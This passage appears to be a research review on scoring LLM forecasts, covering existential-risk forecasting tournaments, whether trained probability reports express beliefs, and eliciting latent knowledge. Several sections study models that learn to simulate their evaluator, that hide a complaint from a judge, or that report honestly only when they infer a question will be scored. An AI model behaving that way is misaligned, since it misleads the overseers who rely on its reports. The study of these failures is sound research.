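### Warning signs that resolve sooner

Another approach is to score forecasts of earlier events that bear on the risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of early indicators that each relate to the long-run outcome in a different way and overlap as little as possible. It is hard to find questions that resolve soon and also matter.

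In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding events that would change forecasts of extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much their view of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

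A conditional tree joins these estimates together. Suppose a forecaster gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and puts the chance of extinction at 3% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%.

A question is valuable if its answer is likely to change a forecaster's estimate by a lot. If only a Yes would change the estimate drastically, and the question almost certainly won't resolve Yes, it has little value. By this measure, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites (p = 0.025).

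The best new question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. The new questions are clearly better, but even the best of them would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The sample was also very small, the forecasters gave many answers quickly, and the scores depend on their predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong.

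A scoring rule can reward the 20% in the example, because someone will find out in 2030 whether the sign appeared, but it can't reward the 3% or the 0.5%. A forecaster can predict every warning sign perfectly and still be wrong about extinction if she misjudges what the signs imply. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether people update as they said they would, which will test whether those people are consistent but not whether they are right.

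### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to score such forecasts in the short run was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who summarised some of the results with the institute. Participants made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

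The table gives each group's median estimates. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI estimates come from a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years. In the AI estimates, extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
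|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

For questions that resolve after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' estimates. Participants gave their own forecasts and, separately, predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They therefore didn't have to change their own forecasts to match the group, but the score also gave them no direct reason to make those forecasts honest or careful.

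People who predicted others well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. There were also only five experts in the top fifth. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone whose own estimate is close to the typical one will score well, whether or not that estimate is right.

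The experts weren't a representative sample either. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader noted that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the report's finding that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement. Estimates can also depend heavily on the question's format. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

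The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the fact that neither side persuaded the other in four months of discussion. It suggests that people looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more freely when the risk of embarrassing feedback was more remote. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried others were. However, someone who sincerely expects the danger to come late would make similar short- and long-run forecasts, so this pattern doesn't show that distant deadlines made people careless.

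By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates of risk were all close to zero, and that none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than the public, but individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

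The experts did better on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, they had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Underestimating the speed of AI progress is a limited reason to distrust a low estimate of the risk from AI, because people can agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether it will kill anyone. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. If the people who did best over eight years share a view of the long-run risk, that will be better evidence than anything the tournament has produced so far, although the extinction forecast itself will still be unscored.

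## Whether the trained reports express beliefs

A scoring rule gives people who already have a credence, such as the forecasters in the extinction tournament, a reason to report it. A language model may have no credence to report, and training might only teach it to write numbers that score well.

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty starts from the forecaster's credence, but the training reward is calculated without one. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and a share f of them resolve Yes. The report with the lowest average Brier loss is f, so training pushes the model towards reporting f whether its credence is f or some other number, or it has no credence at all.

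Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that scoring rules can't elicit beliefs from language models as they do from people, because a model can't receive the payment and may not care about money. Reinforcement learning avoids this objection because the reward changes the model's weights regardless of what the model cares about. But for the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the model is reporting something it believes.

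### Belief or output habit?

The rain forecaster in Brier's paper could have fixed his calibration by saying 50% whenever he felt like saying 90%. Whether he would also have changed his mind depends on what else he does. If he still cancels his own picnics as though rain were nearly certain, the 50% he reports to his employer doesn't express his belief.

A trained model could be in the same position. The reward depends on the number at the end of its answer, so training could raise the score by changing only how the model writes that number. The resulting output habit could draw on the topic, the wording and the amount of evidence to separate likely events from unlikely ones, without affecting the model's decisions. Similarly, an actuary can quote the exact risk of a car journey and never think about it when driving. If trained reports are output habits, the model's advice, bets and plans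 should stay much as they were before training, even where they conflict with its new numbers.

The case that the reports express beliefs is that a model has to keep track of many facts to predict text well. If it already has an internal estimate of how likely the bridge is to open on time, learning to report that estimate should be easier than building a second one from a few thousand scored questions. The reported probability should then agree with the model's other behaviour. A model that reports 70% should accept a bet that breaks even at 60% and decline one that breaks even at 80%. If it then reads that the steel has arrived late, its report and its betting should change together.

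Good calibration can't settle the matter, because it is what both accounts predict.

### What would count as a belief

According to interpretationism, one philosophical view of belief, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. The view does not require the system to have any particular internal workings.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside. A language model's behaviour consists almost entirely of text, which is thin evidence, but researchers can inspect and alter every step of its computation. They propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief:

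- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it follows the rules of probability and doesn't change when someone rephrases the claim.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way for bridges, medicine and arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

A representation can meet each standard to different degrees. A scoring rule rewards only accuracy. When Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, its calibration improved, but the probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening became less consistent with each other. This is evidence against treating its reports as beliefs, although inconsistent reports could still come from a coherent internal estimate.

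Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have nothing that meets these standards. They doubt that attributing beliefs to the models would help in that case. A model's report could then be truthful or untruthful, but not honest or dishonest.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist view. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

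For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes/no decision. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the rule was to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 10%. In another, missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, the choice was whether to take a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three if she thinks the chance of disease is above 10%, and no if she thinks it is below.

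The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each decision, they assumed that

log odds of answering yes = a + b × log odds of z,

where b is positive, and a and b depend on the prompt but not on the case. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

This worked well for the most capable models. When two cases had different answers, the predictions put them in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. The predictions also remained accurate when the researchers tested the formula on a wording of the decision, or a whole domain, that they had not used to fit it.

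In the best models, a single stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. In weak models it recovered much less, and equivalent prompts often produced different decisions. For example, these models often accepted a bet only at a higher chance of disease than the one at which they chose screening, even though the break-even point was the same. These differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted.

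By the interpretationist test, then, capable models have beliefs about these questions, and their stated probabilities measure those beliefs well. The prompts weaken this evidence because they told the models to reason before answering. A model could calculate a probability, compare it with 10% and decide accordingly, even if the probability came from a learned forecasting habit. An interpretationist could reply that a probability that guides all of a model's decisions is a belief, whatever its source. But the experiment doesn't show that the same probability guides decisions the model makes without first calculating one.

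A stated probability partly reflects the particular run of the model that produced it, so any belief it expresses may be specific to that run. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about a case five separate times, then sampled five probabilities from each beginning. Roughly half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the beginnings. In training, four rollouts that give different chances for the bridge may therefore each be reporting the conclusion reached in that run.

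*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a stricter test to medical diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of illness and recommends treating some of them. If the 20% summarises everything the model used, the treated patients should be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, the model used information in its recommendations that it did not include in the stated risk. Stated probabilities often failed this test, though the failures were small for the strongest models.

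Beliefs should also respond to evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested small open models on 1,613 pairs, each with a Metaculus question and a later news item. The models often moved their forecasts in the same direction as the human crowd, but not far enough. Part of this shortfall may come from the scale they used to state probabilities, which ran from 1 to 10 and was too coarse to show a shift of a few percentage points.

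### What a forecaster's activations contain

None of those studies examined a model trained to forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did so in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis made by using reinforcement learning on checkable answers to train Qwen3-8B to forecast. The prompts explain the Brier score to the model and order it, in capital letters, to maximise its score.

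Sarfati and colleagues conclude that their model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will turn out to be right. On 302 test questions with ten rollouts each, the probe had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the stated confidence was about 93%, the model was right 70% of the time.

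Their numbers don't establish this for Eternis-Forecaster. The probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better only in its calibration, which it had learned from tens of thousands of answers labelled right or wrong. Anyone with the same labels could have improved the stated confidence by replacing 93% with 70%, so the model may never have had an internal estimate of 70%.

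The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger in two general-purpose models. The probe had an AUC of 0.783 in GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and the figures for GLM-4.7-Flash were 0.768 and 0.669. These models' activations apparently contained information that their stated numbers lacked. However, after the researchers removed rollouts that gave away the answer or probability early, the probe's advantage was statistically clear only for GLM-4.5-Air. Forecasting training may have already brought such information into Eternis-Forecaster's reports, as the belief account predicts, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that.

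The study also tested whether the written reasoning shows what a forecast depends on. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt, which changed the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have between two samples from the same prompt. Each forecast was an average of only three samples, so some of the 107 shifts may be due to chance. The reasoning reflected the change in evidence much more often when the researchers instead added a fake article. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without citing it on only 2.5%.

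Much of the forecast was settled before the reasoning began. When the researchers made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions. Its confidence ranked the questions in nearly the same order as it did with reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90), and reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. The reasoning is therefore a poor record of where the number came from. This result doesn't favour either account, because before it starts reasoning, a model could have either a belief about the bridge or a habit of giving certain numbers to certain kinds of question.

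### Why a probe may not be reading a belief

A teacher can often predict which exam questions a student will get wrong from their difficulty. Her predictions may be well calibrated even though they don't measure how confident the student feels. Similarly, a probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct can rely on the difficulty of the questions rather than the model's confidence.

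The forecasting study shows signs of this. Probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, already reached an AUC of about 0.76. All ten rollouts of a question are identical at that point, so the probes can't be measuring confidence in the particular answer a rollout later gives. They could be detecting how hard the question is, or whether the news articles contain the answer. Eternis-Forecaster was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles contained the answer and on 26–33% when they didn't.

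In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had built to identify true statements from a model's activations. The probes had been over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of those statements contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected a property that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones. More varied data would reveal this mistake, but properties such as "true and easy to verify online" are much harder to separate from truth, because researchers need settled facts to train a probe.

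Sarfati and colleagues have some evidence that their probe tracks more than difficulty. When they changed the articles, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. But an article can change both how answerable a question is and what the model says about it. To show that the model uses the signal the probe detects, researchers would have to alter that signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

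### Does confidence change what the model does?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, made this kind of intervention in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered four-option trivia questions and could choose a fifth option to abstain. The researchers took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the weak group's average activations from the strong group's, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered 500 other questions.

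The model abstained on 28.2% of questions with no push, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence, and about a quarter from changes in how much confidence it required before answering.

The main difficulty is how the researchers chose the 50 questions. They measured confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference in activations may partly represent an inclination to abstain. Adding it would then change the abstention rate even if the model's view of the answer stayed the same. A cleaner test would derive the difference from questions without an option to abstain, then check whether adding it changes the abstention rate.

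In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they accounted for the probability that the model gave to its answer. Yet it was worse than that probability at predicting whether the answer was right. What a model states can still be a belief in that case, since people act on mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones. The result is another reason to distrust probes trained on correctness, because the signal that best predicts whether a model is right may not be the one it acts on.

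However, the models didn't use their confidence exactly as instructed. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold. When the threshold was 46%, it still abstained about half the time on questions where its answer had a calibrated probability of 80%. Its confidence clearly affected its decisions, but they couldn't be predicted just by comparing the 80% with the threshold.

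### Comparing a model before and after training

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about scoring-rule training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained a model to answer factual questions and state its confidence, using a reward equivalent to RLCR's. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier loss from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier loss of 0.230, so the model had learned more than its average success rate.

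The researchers then compared the model before and after training. The largest change per token was in the digit that stated the confidence, while the words of the reasoning changed little. The overall pattern of activations at that digit stayed nearly the same in every layer. Guo and colleagues interpret this to mean that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had, though they say it doesn't prove that the stated number is the model's true probability of being right.

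An output habit would also leave the activations largely unchanged. The result is mainly evidence against the possibility that training gave the model substantially new beliefs. Even that evidence isn't conclusive, because a comparison of overall patterns can miss a small but important change. Guo and colleagues also used low stated confidence to trigger a search for more evidence, which improved the answers. The stated confidence was therefore useful, but this doesn't show that the model would have used it in its own decisions.

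In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) describes confidence reports that are much closer to a habit. He sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B and trained it to state a confidence based on how many were right. On about 85% of the training questions, the ten answers were either all right or all wrong, so most of the targets were 95% or 5%. After training, the model stated 5% or 95% on 992 of 1,000 test questions. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%.

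Those two numbers carry information, though they are clearly not the model's credences in any ordinary sense. When a copy was trained on the same targets in shuffled order, its reports didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The training was supervised, whereas a proper scoring rule would have penalised reports of 95% for answers that were right 77% of the time. Cacioli also tried this version only after his planned version failed. Still, the result shows that a report can predict correctness without being a credence.

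Most of the other evidence involves no such comparison. Smolin and Wilder tested decisions, as did Kumaran and colleagues, but neither team did so before and after scoring-rule training. *Future-as-Label* and similar studies compared forecasters before and after such training, but only on their reports. Sarfati and colleagues probed Eternis-Forecaster only after its training. In mathematics, they compared Qwen3-8B with a copy trained by DCPO, whose confidence reward isn't proper. The probe's AUC was 0.894 for the original and 0.929 for the copy, so there was no sign that training had damaged the internal signal. But the two models were given different instructions, and the probe's training problems overlapped with those used for DCPO.

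A better experiment would test the same model's reports and decisions before and after training with a proper score, without ever rewarding the decisions. Suppose a model says 95% for a group of bridges, of which 70% open on time, and training teaches it to say 70%. The researchers also offer it a bet that gains one point if a bridge opens on time and loses four if it doesn't. This bet breaks even at 80%, and there are three likely results:

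| What training did | Takes the bet before training | Takes the bet after training |
|---|---|---|
| Drew out an existing belief | No | No |
| Changed the belief | Yes | No |
| Changed only the number | Yes | Yes |

If training led the model to report a belief it already had, the model was already acting as though the chance was below 80%, and its report now matches. If training changed the belief, the new report is also honest, although the model didn't hold that belief before. If training changed only the reported number, the forecasts are still useful to someone planning a bridge opening, but they are a poor guide to what the model will do.

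The researchers would need to test the model on many bets with different break-even points, and on decisions that don't mention probability, such as whether an agent planning a delivery route books a ferry in case the bridge is late. The model should make some of these decisions without writing out its reasoning, so that it can't just calculate a number and apply it. A copy trained on shuffled outcomes would show which changes come from training in general. The researchers could also adjust the model's internal confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and check whether its reports and decisions change together more closely after training than before.

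Until someone runs this experiment, the view that reports express beliefs is better supported for the strongest general models than for the small models that researchers have trained with proper scoring rules. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the strongest models' stated probabilities predict most of their decisions. For the small models, there is evidence that training improves the stated probabilities, but very little about how the models use them.

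## Whether honesty carries over to questions nobody can check

Suppose scoring-rule training works, and a model reports its credence on every question that later resolves. The developer then asks it whether a weld buried in a bridge's concrete has a crack, which nobody will ever find out. Training can't have rewarded the model for honesty on questions like this, because scoring an answer requires a known outcome. The developer has to hope that the model learned to report its credence on all questions, including those that can't be scored.

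The model could instead have learned to predict what the scoring process would record, like the one whose best strategy was to hide a welder's complaint because its judge would never see it. On elections, prices and opening dates, where the records are accurate, this policy and the honest one produce the same reports and so earn the same scores.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and gave it a standard example. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the camera, and the video would look just as good. Yet to predict that video, the system must have worked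 out somewhere in its computation that the camera would show something false. This knowledge is latent because the people watching the video can't see it.

One remedy is to add a "reporter", a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple break-ins, where people can be sure what happened, and then use it on complicated ones. But two different kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in this training. The *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's model of the world and reports it. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, so it gives wrong answers exactly when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If people mislabel even a few training examples, the human simulator scores better because it copies their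 mistakes.

### Two theorems about the evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues, who used the football referee example to separate honesty from truth, also state this problem mathematically. They use one diagram to show how variables in the world affect each other, and a second to show what the agent believes about the world. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable on its evidence. An agent is *robustly capable* if it acts optimally however circumstances change. For example, if a wind gauge jams at zero, a robustly capable weather reporter stops trusting it and estimates the wind from other measurements.

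Honest and truthful answers coincide when the evidence determines the answer and the agent is capable enough. The proof relies on an earlier result that an agent must have a nearly correct model of causes and effects if it performs nearly optimally under all relevant changes to its environment. If the evidence leaves only one possible answer, a perfect model gives that answer a probability of 1. A nearly perfect model therefore gives it more than one half, so the agent's best guess is true. Most forecasts fail the first condition. For example, the evidence available in January doesn't determine whether a bridge will open by June.

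The first theorem about training concerns an evaluator who makes *learnable mistakes*, meaning that on some questions the agent's best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess about the truth. The reward is 1 for matching the evaluator and 0 otherwise, so the optimal answer on those questions is the evaluator's, even though the agent believes something else. Every robustly capable agent is therefore dishonest. Friedl and colleagues conclude that such an agent is an evaluation simulator, but their proof shows dishonesty only on questions where the evaluator errs predictably. It doesn't determine what the agent says about a weld that nobody evaluates.

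The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Consider one agent whose goal is to say what is most likely true, and another whose goal is to say what the evaluator would say. Both give the same answers in training, so both are optimal there, but they disagree on at least one question outside training. If the training method has no way to select between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce either one, so it can't guarantee honesty even with perfect feedback.

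Both theorems assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent isn't mistaken about its evidence. The first also assumes that the answer affects only the reward. The second depends most on the assumption of indifference, since it would not apply to a training method that somehow disfavoured evaluation simulators.

Friedl and colleagues consider plain assertions, such as "the sun is shining", but the same reasoning applies to probabilities. One policy reports the probability that the event happens, and the other the probability that the resolver records it as having happened. They also point out that a scoring rule normally rewards honesty each time a report is made, whereas developers want a model that stays honest in use, when nobody is scoring it.

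### What real outcomes change

Rewarding a model by outcomes removes most of the resolution mistakes it could learn to predict, but even a few matter. Suppose that on one question in a hundred, the resolver counts an official's hint as an announcement, so that an event with a 30% chance of happening has a 70% chance of being recorded as a Yes. Compared with reporting 70%, an honest report of 30% adds 0.16 to the expected Brier loss on that question, or 0.0016 averaged over all questions. This gives the model a small incentive to simulate the resolver throughout training.

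A better resolver would remove this incentive, but the second theorem would still apply because even perfect records contain no information about the weld. The honest policy and the evaluation simulator would earn the same score on every checkable question, no matter how many of these questions the developer added.

However, the theorem shows only that training is not guaranteed to produce the honest policy. Training could still produce it 99 times out of 100, or only once in 100, so the practical question is which policy training tends to find.

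### What might favour the honest policy

One reason to expect honesty to carry over is that it may be simpler to learn than simulating the evaluation. An honest forecaster only has to make a judgment about the bridge, while an evaluation simulator also has to predict how events get recorded. If the records are always right, that extra step never increases the reward. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels can correct some of its errors. But they warn that some systematic errors, such as agreeing with the user, are simple rules too. A language model is also trained mostly to predict what people write, so it may already have learned much of what it needs to predict a record.

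Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator, and then tried to construct a case in which each would fail. For example, they considered penalising computation, because the human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning while the translator just looks up the answer. But translation may need more computation as the predictor's model of the world grows, while imitating a person doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the simulator instead. They left open whether a well-chosen dataset could prevent this.

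"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers rewarding reporters that can answer early in the predictor's computation. The honest reporter, called the translator, can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond. The dishonest one, called the human simulator, normally has to wait until the predictor has worked out the whole video. The paper's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it, so the human simulator can answer first.

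The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares two worlds with identical video. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera. A reporter that simulates a human viewer must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any difference between the worlds, even one unrelated to the diamond.

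Consistency checks may be more useful for forecasts than for the vault, because later outcomes can be used to reward honest answers to related questions. Suppose a model gives our bridge a 30% chance of closing for structural repairs within ten years, and gives an otherwise similar bridge 5%. If it reports the same small chance of a cracked weld for both, the developer can ask what explains the gap between the two forecasts. The model is rewarded for accurate closure forecasts, so it would lose reward by misreporting them to hide the gap. A consistent evaluation simulator could still attribute the gap to something else, such as the foundations. Christiano and colleagues suspect that for any set of consistency checks, some dishonest reporter can pass them all, though they are far from sure that it would be easier to learn than an honest one.

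### Honesty only where somebody will check

A model may also be able to tell which questions will affect its score. Training questions usually name a deadline and a source for the answer, but the questions about the weld and whether the bridge was worth cutting down a wood for have neither. A model could learn to report its credence when a question includes these details and give a more welcome answer when it doesn't, and it would still look honest in every test with known answers.

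The scoring rule by itself gives no reason to do this, but it doesn't discourage it either. If the model thinks a question has a chance k of being scored, reporting r with a credence of p adds only k(r − p)² to its expected Brier loss. Now add the user-satisfaction reward from earlier, which rises by 0.1 as the report goes from 0 to 1. The best report becomes

p + 0.05/k,

up to a maximum of 1. With a credence of 0.3, the model should report 0.35 if scoring is certain and 0.8 if the chance is one in ten. If nobody will ever score the question, it should report 1.

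Developers can make it harder for a model to tell which questions will be scored by writing them all in the same style and choosing at random which ones to score. They could also break open an occasional weld, so that questions about welds are sometimes scored. This works for any kind of question that is expensive but possible to check. It can't help with value judgements or human extinction, because the model can tell from the subject that the question won't be scored.

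Harris and colleagues show that models can adapt their answers to a description of the evaluator. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user had done a one-digit addition correctly, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt said the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a setting that never appeared in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

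The researchers intend this as a way to get honest answers from imperfect feedback. It is promising but unreliable, since three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. The test was also fairly easy, because some training settings already rewarded correcting the user more than agreeing. In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles. Asking for an unbiased evaluator's standard raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% the model scored before that training.

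The same ability is dangerous when the developer doesn't choose the description. A model that gives stricter answers to a strict evaluator can give looser ones when it infers there is no evaluator.

### What has transferred so far

Researchers can't measure honesty on questions nobody can check, but they can leave some checkable questions out of training and pretend not to know the answers. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a 2021 post, Christiano proposed doing this with a model that has read both English and French. Developers would train it to answer English questions about French grammar and the meanings of words, then ask about something not covered in that training, such as whether a writer sounds angry. The model uses tone to predict French text, and the experiment tests whether it will also report that tone when asked. Christiano put the chance of a strong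 positive result at roughly 50%. A sceptic in the post's discussion put the chance of a negative result above 80%.

For calibration, the evidence is mixed. RLCR's large reduction in calibration error (ECE) carried over only partly to subjects outside its training. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found no such improvement when it trained a model on trivia with a Brier reward and tested it on school mathematics:

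| Model | ECE, trivia | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Trained with a Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Trained with an entropy-based reward | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The last reward used targets based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and produced calibration that transferred very well. The Brier-trained model got better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in mathematics, with its AUC rising from 0.54 before training to 0.67. It had learned something general about its own mistakes, but its confidence scores were on the wrong scale for the new subject.

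*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used proper scores to train models to judge scientific hypotheses. In a field left out of training, the model's probabilities stayed largely calibrated, but it lacked the knowledge to rank the hypotheses. About half of the hypotheses were supported, so a model that had merely learned to centre its reports on 50% would keep much of its calibration in a new field.

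Calibration can get worse even when the only change is the website the questions come from. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested standard post-hoc methods for correcting a model's probabilities on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, which the methods hadn't been fitted to. The standard methods made calibration worse, although the paper's own method still worked. Xu and colleagues say nobody has tested whether OpenForecaster's training carries over to expert tournaments or to trading with real money.

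Generally skilled forecasters can still do badly in one field, such as AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it then did. One such miss could be bad luck, but luck does not easily explain a series of misses in the same direction. Some experts still doubt that there is a special problem with forecasting AI.

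These forecasts may well have been honest but wrong, which has similar consequences to dishonesty for someone relying on the reports. People discovered the error because the questions resolved, and the same error on an unresolvable question would go unnoticed.

Another concern is that training a model to give true reports may not make it more honest elsewhere if those reports contradict its beliefs. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained a model to say whether its previous answer was true, hoping this would also make it more candid about hidden objectives. To separate truth from belief, they used hard questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. When they trained it to say these answers were wrong, which was true but contradicted its belief, most of the wider honesty disappeared. When they trained it to say the answers were right, which was false but matched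 its belief, much of that honesty returned.

Outcome-based rewards favour true reports whether or not the model believes them, so they too could teach a model to say things it doesn't believe. The experiment is only indirect evidence about scoring rules because it used yes/no admissions, but it suggests that how far honesty spreads could depend on whether training changes the model's beliefs or only the numbers it reports.

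*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports an experiment that trained a model on either true or false conclusions about whether a text's author was male or female, then asked it about subjects that the Chinese state censors. Both kinds of training changed the model's answers by the same amount, so honesty may not be a single trait that training on one subject can switch on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that probes for truth transferred well between most subjects but failed on lies told to please the user.

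### Scientist AI

Developers could build the difference between the truth and the record into a model's training instead of hoping that the model will learn it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system called Scientist AI, whose predictor only assigns probabilities to statements. Before training, a program would rewrite most documents as claims that somebody made. An inspection certificate, for example, would become "the inspector wrote that the weld was sound". Only direct measurements, computations and proofs would enter the data as plain facts. For each claim, the system must also consider a hidden variable for whether the claim is true.

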